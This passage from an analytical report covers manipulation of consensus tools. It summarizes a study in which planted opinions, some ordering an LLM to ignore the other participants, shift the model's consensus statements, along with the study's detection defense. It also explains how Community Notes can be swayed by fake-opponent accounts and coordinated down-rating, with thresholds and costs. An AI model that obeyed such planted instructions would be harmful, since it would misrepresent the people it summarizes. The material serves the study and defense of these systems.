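None of these accounts by the developers, Tang and independent researchers documents a confirmed case of fake accounts or a hostile flood on Polis. Moats and Tseng mention some indication that advanced users know how to turn the algorithm to their advantage, but don't describe a case. Attempts could still have gone unnoticed or unreported. Organizers can let people take part anonymously through a social media login, and few people examine the votes afterwards. The daily data that Moats and Tseng received contained no IP addresses, so they couldn't have spotted one person using many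 accounts from the same connection. Organizers who find an attack may keep it quiet, as the Project's policy on details encourages. If fake accounts succeeded, the visible result would be a statement that every group supported, which is what everyone hopes to see.

### Instructions planted in written opinions

Polis groups people and scores statements using only votes, so an instruction to the software written in a statement has no effect on the software, and people simply vote on the statement. In some newer tools, a language model reads everyone's written opinions and composes a consensus statement. Participants in those tools can try prompt injection, which means writing text that the model may follow as an instruction.

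*Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the laboratory. It used opinions from a British experiment in which people in groups of about five discussed questions such as whether Scotland should leave the United Kingdom. For each of 62 questions, a model wrote one statement from the real opinions and others after one opinion was replaced with a planted text. Some planted texts contained instructions for the model to ignore the other participants, while others contained invented statistics, false authorities, emotional appeals or assertions that agreement was impossible.

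A second program classified each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it, or ambiguous. The researchers kept only cases where the model had matched the majority view before the attack, which left 35,521 pairs of statements. An attack counted as successful if the position changed, even in a direction the attacker hadn't intended.

With Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded in roughly 26% to 39% of cases for most topic groups. Across the three models tested, direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked best, succeeding in 35% to 52% of cases, while emotional appeals and invented statistics succeeded in 25% to 32%. In a comparison of the changes with party manifestos, success rates with Llama ranged from about 41% to nearly 80% for parties such as Reform UK, the Conservatives and the Northern Irish unionists, and were generally below 27% for the others.

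These rates probably overstate the effect of the instructions. Each planted text replaced a real opinion, and in a group split three to two, removing one person can change the majority even without the instructions. All three models were small, so the rates may not apply to larger or newer ones. Still, this attack needs only one participant, compared with 50 accounts for the hypothetical Polis attack.

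Larger groups don't completely remove the problem. Gudiño and colleagues repeated the test with 26,502 statements by Swiss election candidates, combining five to 40 opinions at a time. Some attacks still worked with more than 30 contributors.

The researchers then built a defense in three stages. A detector deleted suspicious texts, catching 99.3% of the planted ones without flagging any real opinion. Another model reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a few bullet points. Finally, they trained the model that writes the consensus statement to follow the majority. For Llama, the first two stages cut success rates to between 1.8% and 11.8%, and the training cut them to between 0% and 1.9%.

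Those low figures exclude ambiguous statements, and including them made the rates much higher. Gudiño and colleagues also warn that attackers who know the detector can write texts to evade it, and that the bullet points may lose nuance or introduce errors. The defense also would not stop someone from submitting ordinary opinions under several names, because the detector would have no instruction to find, and a model trained to follow the majority would count each name as another person.

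## How Community Notes scores a note and how groups have tried to sway it

A bloc of newcomers can break a consensus on Polis more easily than it can create one. The same seems true of Community Notes, where X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In the organized efforts journalists have documented there, people tried to remove notes rather than publish false ones.

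According to *Community Notes by X*, contributors can rate a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the software records these ratings as 1, 0.5 or 0. A new note has the status Needs More Ratings, and only contributors can see it. If its status changes to Helpful, X displays it under the post. The software keeps recalculating the status as ratings arrive, so a displayed note can later disappear.

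### The scoring formula

The software predicts every rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how readily contributors approve of notes in general. Leniency reflects how much more or less readily a given contributor approves of them. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers on a single scale. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints raises the predicted rating if their signs match and lowers it if they differ. The helpfulness term is the approval left over after the other three terms have explained what they can.

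The software chooses the values that bring its predictions as close as possible to all the actual ratings at once, by minimizing the squared errors plus a penalty for large values. Contributors who rate the same notes the same way end up with similar viewpoints, and a note takes on the viewpoint of the people who like it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that the penalty is 0.15 times the square of the helpfulness term but only 0.03 times the square of a viewpoint. When either could account for the same ratings, using viewpoint therefore adds a smaller penalty.

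X (2025) adds in its documentation that the main version of the model does this twice. After the first round, it keeps only the ratings of contributors with a record of recognizing helpful notes that bridge perspectives. Other versions apply the same formula to other parts of the data, such as ratings from countries where the program started recently.

A note qualifies for display when its helpfulness term passes about 0.40. X set this cutoff and can require a higher score from notes that draw a suspicious number of "incorrect" tags. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, recalculated the scores of notes written since January 2024, using data that now runs to June 2026. No note below 0.40 had Helpful status. Of all the notes, 9.4% had that status and 87.1% still needed more ratings.

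### One-sided and two-sided support

Suppose contributors form two camps, A with a viewpoint of 1 and B with a viewpoint of -1. The overall mean is 0.2, and nobody is unusually lenient or strict. The table gives the best-fitting terms for five invented notes with 100 ratings each. The fit holds the viewpoints, overall mean and leniency fixed and applies the penalties once per rating.

| Ratings on the note | Approval overall | Helpfulness term | Note viewpoint | Displayed |
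|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from A, all helpful | 100% | 0.13 | 0.65 | No |
| 90 from A, all helpful; 10 from B, none helpful | 90% | 0.24 | 0.53 | No |
| 50 from each camp, 80% helpful in both | 80% | 0.52 | 0 | Yes |
| 50 from each camp, 100% helpful in A and 40% in B | 70% | 0.43 | 0.29 | Yes |
| 50 from each camp, 100% helpful in A and 30% in B | 65% | 0.39 | 0.34 | No |

For the first note, any helpfulness and viewpoint that add up to 0.8 would predict A's ratings perfectly. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the best fit makes viewpoint five times as large as helpfulness. The note therefore gets almost no credit for its unanimous support, and another thousand supporters from A wouldn't change that.

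The ten rejections from B in the second row raise the helpfulness term, because the first note's values would predict a rating of about -0.3 from a member of B, and the actual rating of 0 is higher. The note is still far from 0.40. The third note has less support overall than either of them, but its support comes from both camps, so the model has to attribute it to the helpfulness term instead of the viewpoint term.

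Real contributors don't fall neatly into two camps, and X has to estimate everyone's viewpoint at the same time as the notes' scores.

### Why removing a note may be easier

The last two rows of the table differ only in B's approval, which drops from 40% to 30%. That is enough to take the note down, and A can't compensate because all of its raters already approve. To get a note displayed, a group has to find or fake a fair amount of support in both camps, but to remove one it only has to lower approval in one. How many ratings that takes depends on how close the note is to the cutoff and who else has rated it.

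Opponents also don't have to convince anyone that a note is bad to get it hidden. Ordinary users can't see notes rated Not Helpful or notes marked Needs More Ratings, so either status removes a correction from view. An earlier paper by Chuai and other researchers, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), followed 44,664 notes whose first settled status was Helpful. About 30% later lost that status, and all of those went back to Needs More Ratings rather than becoming Not Helpful.

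Timing also helps a note's opponents. Only contributors can see a note before it is displayed. Afterwards, the post's author and followers can see it too, and some of them have a reason to object and are allowed to rate it.

Removal often comes too late to hide the correction from most people, though, so someone who wants to protect a post has to act quickly. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) examined 6,757 posts with displayed notes. About a fifth had at least one further change of note status within 48 hours, and notes that lost Helpful status did so a median of 15.5 hours after first gaining it. Posts whose notes lost that status had received 65.9% of their views while the note was up.

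### Who rates a note after display

Chuai and colleagues used 437,396 notes, which 583,285 contributors had rated about 35 million times between late 2022 and July 2024. X had displayed 43,782 of the notes, and 13,202 of those, or 30.2%, later disappeared. When the researchers reran X's public code, 99.8% of the notes got the same status they had on the platform.

Notes on political posts had about 18% higher odds of disappearing, which would raise a 30% chance to about 34%. The odds were also higher for notes on health posts and on posts by verified accounts or accounts with many followers, and lower for notes on science posts. Notes on posts by left-leaning authors disappeared more often than notes on posts by right-leaning authors.

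Chuai and colleagues compared ratings from the four hours before a note appeared with those from the four hours after. The number of ratings jumped by 39% as soon as the note appeared. The jump was 90% for notes that later disappeared and 17% for notes that stayed. To find out who was rating, they compared each rater's past ratings with those of the note's writer. People with clearly opposing views supplied 7.9% of the ratings in those eight hours, people with similar views supplied 26.5%, and people whose views were in between supplied the rest.

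After notes were displayed, the balance of helpful over unhelpful ratings improved among similar raters and those in between, but worsened among opponents. The split was widest on notes that later disappeared. When the researchers recalculated helpfulness scores without the ratings opponents gave after display, the scores rose, most of all for the notes that had disappeared.

Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of polarized or strategic rating than because of their quality. Their recalculation only weakly supports this. Leaving out the raters most likely to object would raise almost any note's score, and a bridging algorithm is supposed to take their objections into account. A note that passed as common ground only because few opponents had seen it yet ought to disappear. The researchers also fitted raters' viewpoints to the whole dataset, which seems to include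 the ratings they were studying, so a hostile rating could help classify the rater as an opponent.

Their analysis of sources is more persuasive. Opponents' ratings became more negative for notes that cited left-leaning or unbiased websites, but did not clearly change for notes that cited right-leaning ones. The ratings also became more negative for notes with high-quality sources, the reverse of what we would expect if opponents had simply been weeding out bad notes.

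None of this is evidence of coordination, and Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't clearly separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. A thousand people who independently dislike a note leave much the same ratings as a thousand who agreed in a chat group to vote it down.

Notes can fail even when no one is known to have organized to sway them. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2, 2026, a rumor spread on X that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update of the count. An automated feed had added his votes a minute after those of some other candidates. DiResta (2026) reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that contributors wrote 60 notes on 29 posts making the claim, and 51 of the notes debunked it. X displayed none of the 60, although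 the posts had about 25 million views.

DiResta blames partisan disagreement, because an outside dashboard classed nearly all the notes as deadlocked rather than lacking enough ratings. She reports no coordination, but she couldn't have ruled it out, because the data she downloaded covered the notes and their status history, not who had rated them.

### Five accounts in the 2024 UK election

Ratings alone rarely reveal coordination, so investigators look for other evidence. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that tried to protect 84 posts by then prime minister Rishi Sunak and others tied to the Conservative Party. The accounts rated down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. They also regularly added "No Note Needed" notes arguing that the posts weren't misleading, sometimes in identical text. Two of the five were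 active almost exclusively during the election.

Only contributors to the program can see "No Note Needed" notes, which say that a post is accurate. *Fact-check?* (2026) explains that these notes can't get the status Helpful, however well contributors rate them. Their purpose is to persuade other contributors to reject proposed corrections to the post. People also use them for ordinary debate, so writing one isn't suspicious in itself. The notes may not work, either. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) summarizes research finding that posts with such a note are more likely than other posts to end up with a displayed correction, probably because people write them where a correction is already likely.

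The identical wording is better evidence of coordination than the 97%. A lone Conservative supporter who resented the notes might also have voted down nearly all of them, but five strangers wouldn't keep writing the same sentences. It's still unclear who ran the accounts, which could have belonged to five volunteers, to party workers or to one person. Mohammadi and colleagues note that contributors need a verified phone number and an X account at least six months old. These requirements make it harder, but not impossible, to set up five accounts for an election.

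Indicator found that the 84 posts lost an unusually high share of their visible notes, and calls the group relatively effective. This association has other possible explanations. Notes on political posts and on posts by prominent accounts disappear more often in general. Sunak's notes had also attracted attention long before the election. In January 2024, The London Economic's *Tories upset over bombardment of community notes* reported that two-thirds of his posts in one week had received notes, and that a Conservative-leaning outlet had asked Elon Musk, X's owner, to curb them. Many people beyond the five may therefore have been voting the notes down.

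The displayed notes that Chuai and colleagues studied averaged about 183 ratings each. Five votes would be less than 3% of that, so they would be decisive only for a note that was already close to the cutoff or had few ratings from one side. A researcher could test this by deleting the five accounts' ratings from the public data, rerunning the code and checking which notes reappeared. Comparing the results with notes on Labour politicians' posts during the same campaign would also help. Only subscribers can read Indicator's full article, and the public part doesn't give the size of the excess or the notes Indicator used for comparison.

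Indicator acknowledges that some of the group's objections were correct and that the group failed to remove some of the notes. A contributor who votes down a bad note is doing what X asks, even if four friends do the same. But the five opposed nearly every correction on one party's posts, which seems inconsistent with judging each one on its merits. Indicator says this may be the first documented case of systematic manipulation of Community Notes for political purposes. Neither party's press office nor X responded to Indicator's questions.

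### Public calls to vote notes down

Other campaigns have been much more open. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports what the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, found when it searched the messaging app Telegram for appeals to rate notes down. In March 2025 an account called Shadow of Ezra claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine in a phone call. A note rebutting this became Helpful about three hours after a contributor proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it not helpful. About 24 hours later the note was back to Needs More Ratings.

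The appeal was clearly meant to get the note removed, but it may not have caused the removal. Subscribers could vote only if they were also Community Notes contributors, and CJR doesn't report how many were or how many ratings followed. Three in ten displayed notes disappear anyway, so the timing could be a coincidence. The Tow Center found at least 20 more appeals by Shadow of Ezra and a second channel, The General, about notes on their own posts. CJR doesn't report what happened to those notes, but a researcher could test whether the appeals worked by using the public note histories to compare them with similar notes that nobody had campaigned against.

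Such an appeal is also a form of mobilization. The subscribers who responded were presumably real people using their own accounts, and some may have honestly found the note unhelpful. But Shadow of Ezra had an obvious interest in the result, and asked subscribers for a particular rating rather than their own judgment of the note.

After one of his own posts received a note, Musk claimed that state actors had manipulated the program, according to Wikipedia's article *Community Notes*. This is weak evidence of manipulation, because he was objecting to a correction of himself. He had taken a different view in August 2023, when a note on his post about removing X's block function disappeared. He wrote that the note was incorrect and that "the community already voted it away", Social Media Today reported. When a note disappears after new ratings, people may see sabotage or a working system, depending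 on whether they agree with the note.

X could do more than any outsider to settle such claims. The public data hide contributors' identities, so researchers can see that two accounts rate alike but not whether they share a phone or an internet connection. Researchers might miss a foreign operation that varied its wording and timing. If X has evidence of such an operation, it could publish the ratings it considers suspect without naming the accounts, and others could check whether removing those ratings changes any note's status.

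### What X does to keep notes in place

The company expected manipulation from the beginning. *Challenges*, a page from when the program was called Birdwatch, calls coordinated manipulation "a crucial risk for open rating systems". X has since added filters against it, including a comparison with randomly sampled raters. X has also made changes meant to keep notes from appearing and then vanishing, whether or not manipulation is the cause.

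In August 2023, X changed the scoring so that notes would be more likely to stay up once displayed. Social Media Today reported that the company expected to display fewer notes as a result. Chuai and colleagues' data run from before this change until almost a year after it, so their 30.2% combines two versions of the system and may not describe the current one.

X also locks a note's status after a while, which it calls status stabilization. The period is two weeks, according to a contributor's note from December 2023 in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), which cites X's guide. In December 2024 the company extended stabilization to the model that handles newer countries. The lock stops people from voting down old notes, but most campaigns don't need to wait that long. The note Shadow of Ezra targeted lasted about a day. If the lock applies to every status, as the contributor's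 note suggests, it also makes a successful removal permanent.

A more direct approach is to collect more ratings before displaying a note. X trains a second model on notes that have at some point qualified as Helpful, to predict which ones will lose that status. X used to delay notes that seemed likely to lose it by 30 minutes. On March 3, 2025, it raised the maximum delay to three hours and began delaying every note by at least 30 minutes. Contributors can preview and rate the note during the delay. X displays the note if it still qualifies afterward, so the second model can delay a note but not block it.

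This gives opponents a chance to object before the public sees the note, so fewer notes should appear and then vanish. But opponents can still stop a note just as easily, and good notes are delayed. X now accepts delays for up to 60% of the notes that eventually prove stable, compared with 25% before. According to research cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which point a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. A three-hour delay matters most for the notes that would have appeared fastest, though it is short compared with that average.

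Two weeks later, on March 18, X gave the second model more information, including whether a note's ratings had arrived in bursts and how contributors had rated other notes on the same post. It also began releasing a note early if the model later predicted that the note would last. An appeal on Telegram would probably cause a sudden burst of ratings, but a post going viral can cause one too.

The use of ratings from other notes may let a group delay a correction. X gives the example of a post whose existing notes have attracted many "Note Not Needed" tags, which can be a sign that any correction of that post will meet resistance. A group like the one in the UK could add those tags deliberately. That wouldn't lower a new correction's helpfulness score, but it might keep the correction off the post for up to three hours, while most people are reading it. X hasn't reported any case of this.

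## How few raters can change a Community Notes verdict

The five UK accounts and the Telegram appeals were all meant to take notes down. Getting a note displayed without real support from both sides should be harder. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harder by adding invented ratings to a copy of X's real data and recalculating the scores. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied removal by simulating raters, some of them dishonest, and running X's public scoring code on their ratings.

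Both teams tested little more than the scoring formula, outside the live system and without most of the protections X has built around it. Baxter and three other members of Selvam's team work on Community Notes at xAI, which owns X, and Selvam was an intern there. They know the system well but have an interest in how secure it looks.

### Accounts that pose as opponents

The software infers viewpoints only from past ratings, so it can't check whether those ratings were sincere. One person with several accounts can therefore have some rate like one side and the rest like the opposing side, and later have all of them rate the same note helpful. This synthetic consensus requires no bug or break-in, because the software detects real consensus the same way, by comparing people's latest ratings with their earlier ones.

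Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 such accounts, each of which rated 100 randomly chosen notes. Because X publishes its data with a 48-hour delay, the accounts couldn't look up where current notes stood on the viewpoint scale. The researchers instead trained a small program to predict a note's position from its text, and its moderately accurate predictions were enough to steer the accounts. The accounts aimed for viewpoints spread evenly from -0.5 to 0.5, and the Community Notes software placed them between about -0.4 and 0.4.

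A contributor with 100 past ratings wouldn't stand out. The June 2025 data that Truong and colleagues used contain about 133 million ratings from 1.15 million contributors, or 115 each on average.

### Fewer than ten ratings

An invented example helps explain why a few fake opponents can be enough. A note has 69 ratings, about the average on X, all "helpful" and all from people with a viewpoint of -0.5. With X's penalties and average leniency, the note scores 0.28, short of the 0.40 it needs. If three accounts with a viewpoint of 0.4 also rate it helpful, the score rises to just over 0.40.

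Now suppose ten of the 69 raters were real opponents, with a viewpoint of 0.5, who rated the note not helpful. The note's score starts at 0.18, and 17 fake opponents have to rate it helpful before it passes. Fake opponents therefore have the most effect on notes that real opponents haven't rated yet.

Selvam and colleagues did this calculation for real notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. For each note, they repeatedly added whichever rating would raise the score most, and counted how many ratings it took to pass 0.40. The table shows the share of notes that fewer than ten added ratings could push over the cutoff. Each row includes the notes in the rows above it.

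| Notes with a starting score | Accounts with viewpoints from -0.4 to 0.4 | Accounts with viewpoints from -1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below -0.05 (low enough for Not Helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (every note short of the cutoff) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The simulated accounts reached only the narrower range. The wider range covers viewpoints found among real contributors, so it assumes more skillful attackers.

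The paper's abstract gives only the 10.7% figure, which covers what it calls lower quality notes. The figure for all notes below the cutoff is about three times as high because it includes notes that had almost passed. In the whole dataset, 7.9% of notes were rated Helpful. If a similar share of the recent notes were above the 0.40 cutoff, slightly more than half of those between the median and the cutoff would need fewer than ten ratings each to cross it.

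A low score doesn't mean that a note is wrong, though. The notes that debunked the rumor about the Los Angeles primary also failed to appear, so someone who pushed one of them over the cutoff would have helped readers. Fewer than ten ratings couldn't rescue any note that had scored low enough to be rated Not Helpful. The notes that a few raters can push over the cutoff are mostly those with a good deal of support but not enough from both sides. On a divisive topic, those may be the notes that partisans most want displayed.

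These counts are approximate. The program picked one rating at a time, so a better combination might need fewer. The researchers also assumed that attackers could place their accounts exactly where they wanted, but with less precise placement, 99% of cases needed at most one more rating. More importantly, the program left out how other raters would react. A displayed note attracts more ratings, so a bad one may soon lose its status.

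The team also ran the calculation in reverse and found that a handful of hostile ratings could push many displayed notes below the cutoff. On X, a displayed note sometimes has to fall below 0.39 rather than 0.40 before it disappears, which makes removal slightly harder than in the calculation. But hostile raters can also add negative tags, which may raise the cutoff to 0.50.

### How a "Not Helpful" rating can raise a score

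Rating a note down can raise its score. To see why, we can plot the note's ratings with each rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and the rating, minus the overall mean and the rater's leniency, on the vertical axis. If raters' viewpoints stay fixed, scoring the note amounts to drawing the straight line that best fits these points. The slope is the note's viewpoint, and the line's height at viewpoint zero is the helpfulness score.

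In the invented example, all 69 helpful ratings are at viewpoint -0.5. The line has to pass close to them, but the penalties determine its slope because there are no ratings at other viewpoints. The line slopes downward and reaches 0.28 at viewpoint zero.

Now somebody with a viewpoint of -1, further out on the same side, rates the note not helpful. This adds a low point at the far left, which pulls that end of the line down. The line pivots on the stack, so its height at zero rises to 0.33. If the same person had rated the note helpful, the score would have risen only to 0.29. Three "Not Helpful" ratings from people at -1 would raise the score to 0.41, enough to pass the cutoff.

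This is partly reasonable, because if moderates on one side like a note and extremists on that side don't, the note may well be closer to the center than it first seemed. But the software extends the line to people in the middle, none of whom have rated the note. Selvam and colleagues call the effect arguably undesirable and say that using it is rarely the best way to raise a score.

They also derive when it occurs. Let m be the average viewpoint of the existing raters and x the viewpoint of the new one. A "Not Helpful" rating does more for the score than a "Helpful" one if

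variance of existing viewpoints < m(x − m) − a small penalty term

The right-hand side can be positive only if the new rater is on the same side as the average and further from zero. With m = -0.5 and x = -1, it is 0.25 minus about 0.03, so the existing raters must be fairly close together, with a standard deviation below about 0.47. Once people with a wide range of views have rated the note, their ratings keep the line in place and the effect disappears.

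### What ten ratings would cost

Selvam and colleagues estimate that fabricating a consensus on one note could cost as little as $30.50. They assume ten accounts, each with a $3-a-month prepaid phone plan to pass X's phone check. The other 50 cents covers ten ratings, each taking ten seconds at California's minimum wage. Training the program that predicts notes' viewpoints costs almost nothing.

This estimate is probably too low for a single note. It leaves out the 100 notes that each simulated account rated to establish a viewpoint, which for ten accounts would add $50 of work at the same wage. If the phone plans also had to run for the six months before an account can rate, they would cost $180 instead of $30. But someone who reused the accounts could spread these costs over many notes. A political campaign or a company could easily afford any of these sums, so price alone is not much of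 a deterrent.

X could make verdicts harder to manipulate in several ways, but most of them would also burden honest contributors. Stricter identity checks would exclude some of them, and tests to block automated ratings would slow everyone down. A higher cutoff for showing notes would delay good notes or keep them from appearing. The software could also measure viewpoints on more than one scale, which would make it harder for a group to fake the full range of opposing views. But it might then count agreement between people who like jokes in notes and people who don't as agreement across opposing views.

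The researchers prefer random sampling because it stops attackers from choosing who rates a note. At present, anyone with ten accounts can use all ten on the same note. If X counted only the ratings of a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to get ten ratings counted, and the phone plans would cost $3,000 a month instead of $30.

Taken literally, this would leave the average note with less than one rating. X therefore still lets everyone rate, but also asks some contributors for ratings through notifications and a feed called Needs Your Help. According to the Community Notes documentation, these requests favor notes on posts likely to be widely seen. The software now calculates a second score from the requested ratings alone. If the two scores differ by too much, X doesn't display the note.

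The hundredfold increase applies to the hypothetical 1% sample, not to this filter. Selvam and colleagues don't give the share of contributors that X asks, how far apart the scores may be, or how many notes the filter has blocked. People can ignore a request, so those who respond may be keener or more partisan than those who don't. Still, the filter is meant to make manipulation harder, and an attacker can't easily arrange for X to ask the right accounts about the right note.

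### How the formula does with honest raters

Truong and colleagues simulated raters because nobody knows what real contributors privately think of a note. Their simulation has 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, or an average of 92 per note. The distribution of ratings across notes and raters follows X's data, as does the mix of helpful and unhelpful ratings. The researchers randomly draw a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint for each note. A note should be displayed if its helpfulness is above 0.40 and its viewpoint is within 0.5 of the center.

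The formula makes many mistakes even when everyone rates honestly, and how serious they look depends on which notes are in the denominator. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes deserve to be displayed, and the software displays 120 of them along with 60 that don't. It has withheld 40% of the good notes, and a third of the notes it displayed were bad. But it has displayed only 7.5% of the bad notes, and only about 10% of the notes it withheld were good.

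The simulation showed the same pattern. The share of bad notes that got through rarely exceeded 20%, but the share of good notes that were suppressed was above 40% in most conditions. (For the mildest conditions, the paper reports this second share as 30 to 40% in one place and more than 40% in another.) When raters differed widely in how lenient they were, the software suppressed over 80% of the good notes. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of the notes it displayed were bad.

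Many of these mistakes were small. In the baseline condition, the displayed notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been displayed. Displaying a note with a true helpfulness of 0.39 counts as a mistake, while displaying one at 0.41 does not, although a reader would hardly notice the difference.

The formula did much better in a smaller test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes. It suppressed 1.3% of the good notes, and 7% of the notes it displayed should not have been displayed. On X, each contributor rates only a tiny fraction of the notes, so missing ratings are probably a large part of the problem, although the notes in the test also varied less in helpfulness.

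### Collapse at 12%

Next, Truong and colleagues made some of the raters dishonest. These raters judged bad notes honestly but reversed their judgment of any note that deserved to be displayed, and they didn't coordinate with one another.

When about 12% of raters were dishonest and consistently reversed their judgments, the software displayed only bad notes. When dishonest raters reversed their judgments only about 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of raters to cause the same result. The 12% figure is rough because the researchers ran each combination only once. They also gave the dishonest raters perfect knowledge of which notes were good, whereas real saboteurs would have to guess.

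X has a filter supposed to remove people like this. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, the software needs at least ten ratings from a new rater before it can compare her with others and count her ratings. In the version Truong and colleagues modeled, the filter removes anyone whose ratings match the notes' eventual status less than two-thirds of the time.

The filter removed most dishonest raters while they were rare. It stopped working when they made up around 12% of raters, because by then they had changed the verdicts used to measure each rater's accuracy. When dishonest raters vote down a good note and it fails, they look accurate and the honest raters who liked it look unreliable.

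The circularity that Truong and colleagues use to explain the collapse can't be the whole explanation. When they switched the filter off, the error rates were largely the same, and the formula seems to break down at about the same point. This suggests that the filter gave little protection even while it was catching the right people.

### Dishonest raters with a target

Most people who want to manipulate Community Notes presumably want to keep corrections off their own side's posts, not wreck the system. Truong and colleagues simulated this separately, with dishonest raters who vote down good notes only when the notes lean toward one chosen side. They call these raters coordinated, though the raters share only a target.

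When such raters made up more than about 5% of the population, the software began to suppress more of the targeted notes than of the others. At about 20%, it displayed none of the targeted notes that deserved to be shown, while notes on the other side were unaffected. The share of all targeted notes that it displayed, deserving or not, fell from around 20% to around 1%. A targeted campaign needs a larger share of the population than the 12% that caused the general collapse, probably because each participant rates honestly most of the time.

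Divisions among the honest raters can make the campaign easier. The campaign needed between 5% and 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the good notes in the target group, depending on how polarized people were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side or the other side. In some of these runs, the filter did more harm than good. Most of the people it removed were honest, even when it caught many of the dishonest raters.

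X might notice such a campaign because one side's notes would stop appearing. But it would need to know which side each note was on, and the software's estimates of this become unreliable when many raters are dishonest. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend checking notes' viewpoints independently of the software. Even then, a fall in one side's notes could have an innocent cause, such as a run of poor notes.

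Twelve percent of X's 1.15 million contributors is about 138,000 people, far more than in any campaign journalists have documented. But a group that cares about only a few notes just needs enough of the people who rate them. The average note in the simulation had 92 ratings, and 12% of that is about 11, close to the fewer than ten ratings in Selvam's calculation. The comparison is loose because the simulated saboteurs voted on notes throughout the system, which distorted everyone's estimated viewpoints. Ten accounts that concentrate on one note would do much less damage elsewhere, and would need luck or a note near the cutoff to change the verdict.

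### What X's safeguards might stop

Selvam and colleagues describe four safeguards relevant to these attacks. Neither their calculation nor Truong's simulation includes any of the four. Truong's simulation adds only the filter for unreliable raters to the basic formula. The assessments in the last two columns of the table are based on how each safeguard works, not on tests.

| Safeguard | Against accounts faking agreement | Against raters voting a good note down |
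|---|---|---|
| Detecting raters whose ratings are suspiciously correlated | Can discount their ratings or hold the note back | Helps if X drops the ratings entirely |
| Recalculating the score without the 0.1% most active raters | Catches accounts that someone reuses heavily | No help |
| Requiring at least four helpful ratings from each side | Adds a few ratings to what the attacker needs | No help |
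| Comparing the score with one based on requested ratings | Attacker needs many more accounts | No help |

Requiring support from both sides is the weakest defense against synthetic consensus, because the attack works by faking that support. In the invented example, the attacker would need four fake opponents instead of three. The rule does stop the odd case where "Not Helpful" ratings lift a note over the cutoff, because nobody on the other side had rated that note.

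Excluding the most active 0.1% of contributors removes only about 1,150 people. This may be worthwhile for other reasons, since *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small minority supplies a disproportionate share of ratings and is much more polarized than contributors in general. But accounts with about 100 ratings each are far below the top 0.1%, so this safeguard matters only if someone uses them repeatedly.

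Detecting correlated raters is the most direct defense, because accounts that work together on several notes leave a pattern of shared ratings. BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) reported that X extended this detection in May 2025 to look for coordination between note writers and raters. Someone could avoid detection by using each set of accounts only once, but would have to pay for new accounts every time. The $30.50 estimate is most realistic for a group that wants to push a single note and doesn't mind losing its accounts.

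Three of the four safeguards only add conditions that a note must meet before X displays it, so they can block a fraudulent note but can't restore a good one that hostile raters have pushed below the cutoff. The correlated-rater check might restore one, depending on how X applies it. Social Media Today interprets the May 2025 update to mean that X treats coordinated ratings as if they came from one user, whether they are for or against a note. But in the description Social Media Today quotes, X promises only to prevent suspect ratings "from contributing to notes achieving helpful status", which covers only ratings that support a note.

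X's published defenses are therefore strongest against synthetic consensus, which researchers have demonstrated offline, and weaker against organized down-rating, which people have attempted in practice. Selvam and colleagues describe Truong's simulation as complementary to their work but don't discuss whether the safeguards would prevent the collapse at 12%. X has released the new filter in its open-source code, so researchers could rerun both tests with as many of the safeguards switched on as the public data allow and count how many ratings it then takes to change a verdict.

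## Documented gaming of the people and platforms that supply AI preference data

Outsiders can rerun Community Notes because X publishes its ratings and code. AI developers publish far less about the people whose judgments they train on, so evidence about gaming in their rater pools comes mainly from leaks, surveys of researchers who hire similar workers, and experiments on copies of old votes.

Contractors supply much of the preference data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes paid annotators, often crowdworkers, working inside managed production systems. The developer or its vendor decides who can take part and what they rate. For example, Skywork, which builds reward models, prioritized pairs of answers it had labeled "objective" and discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't tell which answer was better,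 according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

Comparison sites are open to volunteers. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, then sees the models' names. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allows anyone to vote. Arena chooses the models and says it shows the best ones more often to improve the user experience. It uses the votes mainly to rank models, but anyone can download a set of more than 100,000 votes, so developers can also train on them.

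Chatbot users can give feedback with the thumbs up and thumbs down feedback buttons. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM Hypnosis* that providers often rely on ordinary users as well as paid annotators, and periodically update their models with the users' feedback.

| Source | Who can rate | Who chooses what they rate | Pay |
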